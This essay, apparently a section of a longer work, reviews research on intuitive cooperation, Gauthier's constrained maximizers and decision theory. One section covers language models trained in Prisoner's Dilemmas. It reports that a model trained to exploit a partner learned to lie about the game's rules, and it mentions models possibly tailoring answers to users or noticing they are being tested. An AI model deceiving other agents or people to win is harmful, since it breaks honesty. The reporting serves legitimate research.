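Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Among participants who followed the time rules, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more.

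The two results differ because the deadline was much harder to keep than the delay. About 66% of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the delayed group answered too early. Excluding everyone who broke the timing rules removes most of the slow deciders from the hurried group but keeps them in the delayed group. This biases the comparison if slow deciders are less generous to begin with, and in Rand's data they had contributed less.

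Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 80% of their money, that the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%, and that the instructions affect neither. If people who miss the deadline are excluded, the hurried group loses its slow half and averages 80%. Everyone in the other group can wait as instructed, so that group keeps both halves and averages 65%. The comparison then shows a 15-point effect of the instructions when there is none. Something similar seems to have happened in the Budapest laboratory, where the 101 students in the hurried group contributed 85.7% on average, but the twenty who met the deadline contributed 96.2%.

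Counting everybody avoids this bias, but it can hide a real effect if few people follow the instructions. The instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds, and the other group between 22 and 34. The instructions also raised the share of people who decided within ten seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%. If hurrying affected only those extra people, an average effect of 1.86 points, the top of the confidence interval, would mean about 7 points for each of them. The replication is consistent with an effect of that size, but not with the original 15 points.

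### Where the effect stands

Rand's meta-analysis of 2016 pooled 51 studies with 15,850 participants. The studies used several ways of making people rely on intuition, of which time pressure was one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, intuition raised cooperation only in games where defecting always paid more. The studies of time pressure showed the same gap between the two ways of counting:

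| Extra contribution under time pressure, in percentage points | All participants | Only those who kept to the time rules |
|---|---|---|
| Student experiment, 2012 | 8.6 | 15.31 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories, 2017 | −0.37 | 10.37 |
| Time-pressure studies in Rand's meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |

With $4 to give, 1.3 points is about five cents. The 8.6 points in the first row could also be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero.

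Results also differed by who ran the studies. *Is intuition really cooperative?* counts 27 studies in Rand's meta-analysis that manipulated decision time in social dilemmas. Groups unconnected with Rand's team ran twelve of them, and none of those found that time pressure raised cooperation. The paper also reports a new experiment in which more people met the deadline, and which did find the effect. But *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect, even after excluding participants who had misunderstood the game.

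Other ways of preventing thought have had the opposite effect. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) found that people tended to act selfishly when put under extreme time pressure or after their self-control had been exhausted. The researchers suggest that people need a moment's thought before a cooperative habit takes effect. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people cooperated less when a second task occupied their minds.

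How a game is described may affect cooperation as much as how long people have to decide. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* compared two versions of a dilemma with equivalent payoffs. In one, people pay into a common fund, and in the other, the money starts in the fund and they decide how much to leave. Deliberation made people more selfish when they were paying in and more cooperative when they were deciding what to leave. Cooperation remained high in both versions even when people deliberated, and a preference for cooperating with cooperators predicted it well.

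These studies give little support to the idea that people generally cooperate more when they think less. Any average effect of time pressure is probably small, and its direction changes with the game. Many people also cooperate after thinking about it, which the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain.

### When a habit of cooperating survives

A habit of cooperating could still spread among agents who care only about their own payoffs. Adam Bear and Rand published a model of this in 2016, and Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate it before extending it. It works as follows:

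1. Two agents meet. With probability 1 − *p* they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner *b*.
2. With probability *p* they play a game with a future, in which a cheat would lose later cooperation or a good name. Each then gets *b* − *c* if both cooperate and nothing otherwise.
3. Each agent draws a random cost of deliberating, between 0 and *d*. This stands for the time and attention that thinking takes.
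4. If the cost is no higher than the agent's threshold, *T*, the agent pays it, finds out which game it is in and chooses accordingly. If the cost is higher, the agent follows its intuition, which is the same in both games.
5. Agents with higher payoffs multiply, so the more successful intuitions and thresholds spread.

If an agent's partners all cooperate in games with a future, an intuition to cooperate earns it *b* − *c* more than an intuition to defect in each of those games and *c* less in each one-shot game. Cooperating by intuition is therefore better on average when *p*(*b* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*. If cooperating takes 1 from the agent and gives 4 to the partner, more than a quarter of all games must have a future for this to hold.

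Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a population of habitual defectors is also stable, whatever the value of *p*. To determine which habit evolution favours, Bear and colleagues compare how well the two habits do when half the population has each one. With the payoffs above and deliberation costs of up to 1, the cooperative habit does better once *p* reaches about 0.3.

An agent with this habit gains nothing by deliberating in a game with a future, because it would have cooperated anyway. Deliberating helps only in a one-shot game, where the agent can raise its payoff by *c* if it defects. The agent should therefore deliberate only when the effort would take no more than *c*(1 − *p*) from its payoff. If 80% of games have a future (*p* = 0.8) and *c* is 1, this limit is 0.2, so the agent deliberates in 20% of its games and cooperates without deliberating in the other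 80%, including the one-shot ones.

The result that agents deliberate only to defect depends partly on how the model treats the effort of thinking. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that under other assumptions about this effort, evolution can also favour agents who deliberate to overcome an impulse to defect. The model also leaves out agents who care about their partners, and such agents might think carefully in a one-shot game and still cooperate.

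In Bear and colleagues' extension of the model, an agent that deliberates can mistake a game with a future for a one-shot game and lose the benefit of cooperating. This gives it a reason not to deliberate even when deliberating takes little effort. If the mistake happens 10% of the time and the payoffs are as before, the risk outweighs the possible savings once more than three quarters of games have a future, and the best policy is to cooperate without ever deliberating. In another extension, agents have a rough feeling for which game they are in. If games with a future are common enough, evolution favours agents who ignore this feeling and always cooperate.

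### Cooperating without looking

In Bear and Rand's model, agents cannot see whether a partner has stopped to think, but real people often can, and they may hold it against the partner. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of a colleague asked to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has.

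The model is a repeated game. In each round, Ada receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by defecting. She may open it or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or defects. Ben sees whether she looked and what she did, and he can end the relationship. If he doesn't, there is some chance of another round.

Suppose Ada and Ben each get 1 in every round in which Ada cooperates. If she defects, Ben loses 10, and she gets 2 nine times out of ten and 12 one time in ten. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a relationship that Ben never ends lasts five rounds on average and is worth 5 to Ada if she always cooperates.

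If Ben objects only to defection, Ada will open every envelope. She cooperates when she finds a 2, but when she finds a 12 she takes it, because it is worth more than the whole relationship. In nine rounds out of ten Ben gains 1, but in the other he loses 10. He therefore loses 0.1 per round on average and would do better to avoid her.

If he instead leaves as soon as she looks, even when she goes on to cooperate, she does best to keep the envelope closed. Cooperating without looking brings her 5, while defecting without looking would bring her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 on average. In general, an agent who looks will cooperate every time only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation, whereas for an agent who doesn't look, it only has to be worth more than the average temptation.

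Neither player has to work this out. In computer simulations, Hoffman and colleagues let strategies spread according to their success, and cooperation without looking emerged from many random starting points, although always defecting was also stable. They think people distrust those who look and feel that looking is wrong. Deliberation is fairly easy to notice because it slows people down, widens their pupils and sometimes makes them blush or stammer.

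The envelope helps Ada less in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where she already knows that defecting would gain her 2. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015) describes a single-round version in which Ben decides whether to trust Ada after seeing whether she looked. Ada moves last, so if she cares only about her payoff, she cooperates without looking only when cooperating is better for her on average. Refusing to look can protect a generally profitable habit from a rare large temptation, but it can't protect cooperation from a temptation that is there every time.

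In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan and colleagues (2016) tested whether people behave like this. In their first experiment, participants could choose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy.

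Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) repeated 26 online social science experiments and got the original result in 54% of them. According to FORRT's online atlas of replications, the failures included *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, by Jordan and colleagues. But *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments in which people again trusted those who helped without calculating. People who punished someone without considering the cost to themselves did not earn this trust.

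People may also trust a refusal to calculate when it helps nobody. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, someone who makes a sacrifice to contribute shows that she would later make one to repay trust. This signal doesn't depend on whether the contribution benefits others, so a display of loyalty that helps nobody can work as well as real help. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may demand the display even from people with a good excuse for not making it. By this reasoning, a gang could value unthinking obedience for the same reason friends value unthinking help.

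### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank had argued in the 1980s that emotions can solve commitment problems. A person who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. The guilt is useful because she feels it at the moment of temptation, when she might otherwise weigh the future benefits and decide to cheat. It also makes her a more attractive partner, provided others can recognise it. Frank thought they often can, because expressions of emotion are hard to fake. Some people will still imitate them, and if checking takes effort, honest people and cheats can coexist. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites Frank among the researchers who have studied how emotions and cheap talk help strangers trust each other in one-shot experiments.

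Suppose Ada would feel guilty about betraying Ben if he cooperated, and that this guilt would lower her payoff by 3. Defecting when Ben cooperates is then worth 2 to her, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If Ben defects, she feels no guilt about defecting too, and gets 1 rather than the 0 she would get by cooperating. Her guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, in which she should cooperate if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to do so.

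This removes the doubt about her own reasons but not about her partner, so she cooperates without becoming easy to exploit. It also works with the envelope open, as long as the temptation isn't too large. Guilt worth 3 would not stop her from taking the 12. But it works by changing her payoffs, so Frank's argument gives an agent without such feelings no reason to cooperate.

### Habits in an unfamiliar game

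A habit also depends on the circumstances that formed it. Bear and Rand, writing for Evonomics, recommend institutions that make cooperation advantageous most of the time, since people will then cooperate by default, even when it isn't advantageous. By the same reasoning, the habit should fade among people who mostly face situations where cheating is advantageous.

*Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) mentions, as evidence of such fading, that time pressure had less effect on people who had often played laboratory games. The 2017 replication doesn't support this. Its 2,000 participants with no experience of similar studies should have shown the effect most clearly, but those under time pressure contributed 2.19 points less than the others. In Cone and Rand's own experiment, time pressure raised cooperation when the game was presented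 as a competition, but not when it was presented in the usual way. They take this as a sign that people intuitively favour cooperation itself, rather than following whatever norm the description suggests. But it also means that the wording of the instructions can affect whether time pressure changes people's behaviour.

Even where the habit exists, it is not reliable cooperation. In Bear and Rand's model, an agent that acts on intuition cooperates without checking its partner, so any defector can exploit it in a one-shot game. An agent that deliberates is safe from defectors, but it also defects against partners who cooperate. If an agent forms its habit where 80% of games have future consequences and then moves to a place where only 10% do, the habit will lower its payoff by 1 in most games until the habit changes.

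The habit also weakens as thinking gets easier. With the same payoffs and 80% of games having future consequences, the agent cooperates in 80% of one-shot games if deliberating can reduce its payoff by anything up to 1. If the maximum reduction is 0.4, it cooperates in half of them. If the maximum is 0.2 or less, the agent always deliberates, so it recognises every one-shot game and defects.

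## Cooperation and training in language models, from 2024

A language model does not choose its training, just as people do not choose the experiences that form their habits of cooperating or cheating. The model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. Researchers can use such training to give a model a disposition and compare its choices before and after, which nobody could do with Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

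### Skill and attitude

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. According to the research group Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test skill, such as working out what CDT recommends in a given case, and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box or two, and have no agreed answer. A model can therefore correctly identify what CDT recommends and still recommend a different choice.

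The best models now answer almost all the skill questions correctly. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, where guessing would score 40%.

The 2024 study found that more skilful models agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Both skill and agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation to answer.

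"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong name for this attitude, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 considered FDT or a related theory. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found a similar mixture in models from early 2026. They take one box in Newcomb's problem but, unlike a naive follower of EDT, they smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as Yudkowsky's story about chewing gum.

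These answers may partly reflect what the models have read. In one response, Mythos 5 recognised a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer they defend, and gave that answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have played some part.

### Training Kimi against copies of itself

In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They describe the experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

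The researchers wrote 32 prompts that disguised the game. In some, the players were fishing crews or market traders. In others, the model wrote a haiku, and only whether the haiku mentioned a river counted. Every prompt stated that the other player was the same model reading the same text. Four added that the model's choice had no direct effect on the other player's. Half the prompts raised the reward for a lone defector from 2 to 10. None contained the words "cooperate", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

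At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. After 70 steps, Kimi had settled into defecting.

The researchers then asked Kimi about decision theory in general. Over 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. The rest involved predictors, larger groups, stag hunts or abstract principles, so training had changed more than Kimi's response to one kind of game. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the skill questions correctly.

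After training, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, compared with none of 20 before training. But mentioning people who disagreed was enough to change its answer. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi did not say yes in any of 20 samples, before or after training. Its reasoning usually ended up agreeing with the forum's view that cooperating is rational.

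### Why the scoring favours defection

Let *c* be the share of answers in a group that cooperate. With the smaller temptation and a large group, the scores are:

- Cooperating: *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × (−1) = 2*c* − 1
- Defecting: *c* × 2 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = 2*c*
- Group average: *c*(2*c* − 1) + (1 − *c*)2*c* = *c*

A cooperating answer therefore scores 1 − *c* below the average, and a defecting answer scores *c* above it. If 90% of the answers cooperate, cooperators score 0.8, defectors score 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Training makes defecting more likely, so the next group's average will tend to be lower. Defecting still scores 1 more than cooperating in that group, so the decline continues until almost no answers cooperate and the average is close to 0.

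The average is highest, at 1, when everyone cooperates. But if all 16 answers cooperate, or all 16 defect, they all match the average and training changes nothing. Universal cooperation therefore lasts only until an answer happens to defect.

One reader suspected that the mistake was subtracting the average, which makes a group of cooperators look no better than a group of defectors. The researchers replied that training on the raw scores would have the same effect on average, with more noise. Cooperating can become more likely only if defecting becomes less likely, so only the difference between their scores matters. Defecting has the higher score because the method credits each answer with its own points and treats the other answers as given, as Sidney Nagel did with the other letters in Hofstadter's experiment.

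Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already studied this problem in 2021, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They considered a family of learning methods in situations where rewards depend on the agent's general policy as well as its action. They proved that an agent that explores enough can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT.

Other scoring rules would reward cooperation:

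| What the score counts | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own points against the rest of the group | 2*c* − 1 | 2*c* |
| Both players' points added together | 1 + *c* | *c* |
| The answer's own points against a copy that always makes the same choice | 1 | 0 |

The researchers think that AI companies probably use something like the second rule when they train teams of agents. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested the third rule, which would require fixing the two copies' randomness so that they always make the same choice.

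With the larger temptation, where a lone defector gets 10, defecting scores 10*c* and the group average is 9*c* − 8*c*². This average is highest, at about 2.5, when nine sixteenths of the answers cooperate, and it falls to 1 if everyone cooperates. Adding both players' points together would then favour cooperation only until *c* reached nine sixteenths. To follow the best shared policy, a model would have to cooperate at random slightly more than half the time, much as Hofstadter's players had to roll a die before sending a telegram. The researchers suggest giving a model an external source of randomness for such cases, because they think teaching it to randomise internally would be dangerous.

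### Second thoughts in the model's reasoning

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about one of the prompts at three points in training. In the prompt, two traders at a one-day fair must each either hold the standard price or slash it, and slashing is equivalent to defecting.

At step 1, Kimi first concluded that slashing was better whatever the other trader did, and that its copy would conclude the same. It then wrote "Actually, wait" and considered whether both might hold, but decided they would not because nothing enforced it. On a third attempt, it recalled Hofstadter's superrationality and concluded that it should hold because its copy would make the same choice. It then considered whether the two were really correlated, whether it could trick its copy, and whether different random seeds would make slashing safer, but in the end it held.

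Kimi's reasoning initially favored defecting, and it cooperated only because it reconsidered. Hofstadter's slow thinkers would have stopped before they reached the argument for cooperating. Kimi reached that argument but still treated the question as open, so its choice depended partly on where its reasoning stopped.

At step 35, Kimi reached the argument for holding sooner, tested it several times and kept to it. At step 70, it considered once whether there was any reason to hold, concluded that its choice could not influence the other trader, and slashed. It still noted that the other trader was a copy, but now inferred from this that both would slash. Symmetry is consistent with both traders holding or both slashing, as in Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic.

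The argument that persuaded Kimi at step 1 also overstated the correlation by treating the copies as "perfectly correlated". A language model's answers are usually partly random, so one copy may cooperate while the other defects, even if both have the same prompt and therefore the same probability of cooperating. Training relied on this variation, because it would have had nothing to reinforce if all 16 answers had always matched.

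Whether EDT recommends cooperating therefore depends on what the model believes about its own tendencies. If it knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate, its choice gives it no new evidence about its copy, and EDT recommends defecting, as in Eells and Jeffrey's objection. If it instead considers every probability of its cooperating, from 0 to 1, equally likely, it should think its copy has a two-thirds chance of cooperating if it cooperates and a one-third chance if it defects. Its expected payoff is then 1/3 from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so EDT still recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating only if the first chance exceeds the second by more than one half. For that, the model must think that it nearly always gives the same answer to this prompt, without knowing which answer.

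### How much ordinary training might matter

The researchers designed their experiment to show the effect as cheaply as possible. They think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on such obvious dilemmas against its twin. Other training with several agents might push a model towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, but there could be far more of that training. Further training might also easily reverse the shift towards CDT. The researchers don't estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

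Current models show little sign of training that favors causal decision theory (CDT). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 samples. One of DTBench's developers took the trend away from CDT as evidence that companies do not yet do much of this training.

Another commenter doubted that such answers reveal a model's real preferences. Few people ask about FDT unless they favour it, so a model may be giving the answer those users are likely to prefer. This could explain why models often name FDT, but it doesn't readily explain why Kimi's answers to the same questions changed after training. The training scored only Kimi's choices in the games, not its opinions about decision theory.

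### Training models to cooperate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train language models to cooperate without being exploited. In Trust-and-Split, one of their repeated games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. Neither can see the other's hand, but they exchange messages before proposing a split. They do best in the long run if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

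The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5, in three ways. The table gives the average score per round. The greedy player is a model trained only to increase its own points.

| Training rewards | Paired with its own kind | Paired with a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

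Adding the points together solves the problem in Kimi's training, and the resulting models cooperated almost perfectly with each other. But they also let greedy players exploit them, because their training had given them no reason to protect their own share.

Advantage Alignment adjusts the credit for each action according to how well the agent has done in recent rounds. Training reinforces actions that benefit the agent's partner if the agent has done well, and actions that make the partner worse off if it has done badly. The models learned something like tit-for-tat and averaged 2.96 points per round in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Without the adjustment, they always defected and averaged 1 point.

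Even so, the method does not always produce reliable cooperators. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. The successful models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split, averaging 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether other models could learn to exploit a fixed partner. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, a newly trained model learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model found no better strategy than cooperating. The Advantage Alignment model thus withstood an opponent that was free to use misleading arguments, but it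 could also punish that opponent in later rounds, which Ada cannot do in a single round.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained cooperation carries over to new games. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from a repeated public goods game. They then tested it in that game and three others, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the model could see the previous 80 rounds, it cooperated more than before training in all four games, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points. In three of them, it cooperated almost every time.

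The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the action that followed, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly just to cooperate. They also told the model in its prompts that another round was very likely, which gives even a straightforward maximizer a reason to cooperate that it would lack in a one-shot game. Neither Liu's team nor Piche's gave its trained models the argument for defecting and asked them to choose again.

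Without special training, many of the models that Liu and colleagues studied cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw the last two rounds, and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. Cooperation often fell less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models that don't reason explicitly, such as GPT-4o, with models that do, such as o1. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning models can cooperate less.

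On DTBench, by contrast, more computation made models more favourable to EDT, and so to cooperating with copies. The partner may explain the difference, since a model that thinks longer can find the symmetry argument for cooperating with a copy but may find only the dominance argument for defecting when its partner is a stranger.

A game with a known last round is a harder test of cooperation, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma that the models knew would last ten rounds. Some models always defected, some cooperated until near the end and then defected, and some still cooperated in the tenth round. McClennen expected a constrained maximizer to cooperate in the last round with another constrained maximizer. But a model that cooperated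 with everybody would also cooperate in that round, and we could distinguish the two only by how they behaved towards defectors.

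## Whether setting doubts aside is self-modification

Playing a model against defectors can show what disposition it has, but not whether an agent that sets aside the thought of defecting has changed itself or only acted on a disposition it already had. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh raised a version of this question in the late 1980s, when he asked what a person must be like to be one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

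### A forced act or a new preference

Gauthier describes cooperation as both constrained and voluntary. Ada holds back from taking the 5, and she does so freely. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that both can't be true, because her disposition must be one of two things:

- A mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait, a hypnotic compulsion or a strong habit, that makes her cooperate with similar people whatever she wants at the time.
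- A revised set of preferences, in which she wants to cooperate with people who share that preference more than she wants the 5.

MacIntosh thinks that either a mechanism makes the agent cooperate or she has new preferences, since her behaviour either expresses the preferences she has at that moment or it doesn't. If a mechanism makes her cooperate, she is constrained, but she isn't choosing, and her behaviour is irrational by the standard of her own preferences. If she has new preferences, she cooperates freely and rationally, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants.

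MacIntosh finds support for both readings in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier writes that a constrained maximizer knows she is not choosing the maximizing act, which suggests that something stops her from acting on her preferences. But he also writes that an honest person judges it irrational to take advantage of exceptions, which suggests that she no longer wants to. The philosopher Richmond Campbell took the constrained maximizer's disposition to be a stable reflex. MacIntosh thought the theory worked better with new preferences, and reserved the restraining mechanism for people who cannot come to care about fairness. They could make themselves cooperate, but they would not be acting rationally when they did.

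MacIntosh's first category includes both a person under a hypnotic compulsion, who can't defect, and a person with a strong habit of keeping her word, who can. Holton's agent, who leaves a settled question closed, still prefers 5 to 3 and is free to take the 5. MacIntosh could call her cooperation irrational, but it would be odd to say that anything forced it on her. His two options cover every answer to whether her act expresses her strongest preference, but not every answer to whether she could have done otherwise.

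### Why the disposition would not last

Gauthier's test of a disposition is whether having it maximises the agent's utility. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that by this test Ada should drop her cooperative disposition just before she would act on it. While Ben is still deciding, the cooperative disposition is worth 3 to her and a defector's is worth 1. Once he has cooperated, the cooperative disposition is still worth 3 but a defector's is worth 5, so she should switch to a defector's disposition and defect. Ben can foresee this, so he defects, and she gets 1.

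Gauthier could reply that Ada should adopt a disposition she will be unable to revoke. MacIntosh answers that this would explain why she cooperates but would not make her cooperation rational, because the test would still require her to revoke the disposition. He thinks other versions of the test fail in the same way, such as asking which disposition is best overall, or which commitment she had to make to gain some advantage. After Ben has moved, a commitment to defect is best overall from then on and brings its own advantage. Ada then has two commitments that pass the test, and MacIntosh would have her follow the later one because it takes account of her new situation.

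Someone who follows FDT would reject this last step. MacIntosh judges each disposition by what it can still cause, which leaves out Ben's cooperation because it has already happened. FDT was meant to replace that way of judging. McClennen's resolute chooser would also refuse to restart the comparison halfway through the plan.

Gauthier suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not deliberate in the most advantageous way, since others would know that her commitments were empty. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) agrees but thinks that commitments will always lapse if the agent's desires stay the same.

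### Changing one's preferences for a reason

In MacIntosh's own solution, Ada keeps the ordinary rule of maximising but changes what she wants. Before meeting Ben, she asks which preferences would best serve the ones she has now. If she wanted to cooperate with people like herself, Ben would see this and cooperate, and she would get 3 instead of 1. So she should acquire that preference and then cooperate, and at neither step does she have to act against the preferences she has at the time.

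It is not obvious which preferences she should acquire. Suppose she comes to like mutual cooperation best, exploiting Ben second, mutual defection third and being exploited by him least. MacIntosh gives these outcomes values of 40, 30, 20 and 10. If Ben has the same preferences, they choose in secret, and she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she expects a value of 25 from either choice. Her new preferences have removed the doubt about her own reasons, but she still doesn't know what Ben will do.

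MacIntosh therefore gives her a preference for cooperating, for its own sake, with anyone whose preferences are suitably like hers, unless she expects that person to defect. She then has a reason to cooperate as soon as she knows Ben's preferences. But she also prefers to defect against people who cooperate unconditionally, so she isn't a reliable cooperator in the sense used here.

The new preferences have to replace the old ones. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers an agent who still ranks exploiting her partner above mutual cooperation, but adds a preference for acting as if she ranked them the other way round. She then has two contradictory rankings of the same outcomes, and MacIntosh thinks no choice can be rational for her until she has a single ranking.

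A separate question is whether anyone can change her preferences because it would be useful. In his 2013 article, MacIntosh compares an exoskeleton that forces its wearer's finger onto a button with a pill that changes a person's desires. The wearer doesn't act when the exoskeleton moves her finger, but someone who has taken the pill does act, because she does what she now wants to do.

MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent wouldn't need the pill. People come to desire an act without any technology when they see that it would achieve something they want, and they change their beliefs when they receive new evidence. He thinks a rational agent's desires would change just as automatically once she saw that different desires would serve the old ones better.

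Such an agent is hard to classify. Her preferences change because the change serves her purposes, but she doesn't do anything to bring it about. Her desires have always responded to usefulness. If Ada is not like this, she will need the pill, and taking it would clearly be self-modification.

The comparison with belief is questionable. Wet streets are evidence that it has rained, but the usefulness of wanting to cooperate doesn't show that cooperating is worth wanting. MacIntosh can reply that on the view Gauthier shares with Hume, reason doesn't judge what people ultimately want, so the new desire can't be mistaken. But his argument also applies to threats. A leader who wants above all to minimise harm may be able to deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. MacIntosh concludes that she should come to want to retaliate if the threat fails. Readers who reject this conclusion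 have reason to doubt that usefulness can justify a change of desires in Ada's case either.

### Agents who bind themselves

Some agents would be better off if they could avoid deciding afresh at each choice. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and so on without end. Each offer is good, so he accepts them all and never leaves Hell. If he could bind himself to accept exactly ten offers, he would spend ten days in Hell and then twenty in Heaven.

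Arntzenius and colleagues define binding as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to future courses of action. They think an agent who lacks this ability can still be rational, even though it will be exploited in some situations.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two ways of understanding the ability to bind oneself. An agent might have an extra option, an act available now that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan. Or she might have extra willpower, so that she always carries out what she has planned. Arntzenius and colleagues need the extra option. Willpower can't help someone who follows standard decision theory at every step, because she would stop following the theory if she carried out a plan that it forbids at some later step.

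The same is true of Ada. If she follows CDT and has an extra option that fixes her later move, she can take it without changing her decision rule. If she has only willpower and uses it to cooperate, she must be following some other rule when she does.

Meacham allows for binding acts that settle what the agent will do in one kind of situation and leave her other choices open. Ada could bind herself to cooperate if Ben has cooperated, and otherwise decide as usual. This would protect her from cheats, unlike binding herself to cooperate whatever Ben did.

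As Schwarz pointed out, a bound agent carries out her plan without deciding to. So if Ada is bound, she doesn't set her doubt aside when the time comes to act, because she has no decision left for it to influence. This is the clearest example of a mechanism in MacIntosh's sense.

Schwarz also shows how one might get from binding to FDT. Suppose people turned themselves into agents who blindly make whatever choices successful agents make in a given situation. One might then say that they could instead deliberately choose acts because successful agents are disposed to perform them. An observer might see no difference between the two kinds of agent, but only the one who deliberates could explain why she was cooperating.

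### "Why wouldn't you just not do them?"

Commenters on LessWrong have argued about whether an agent must change itself at all to hold firm. The exchange began with the observation that a company can gain bargaining power by sending an employee who has no authority to negotiate. Yudkowsky objected that this would not work among agents with a completed timeless decision theory. He asked why an agent that would be stronger without certain options wouldn't rewrite its source code to remove them or, more simply, "just not do them."

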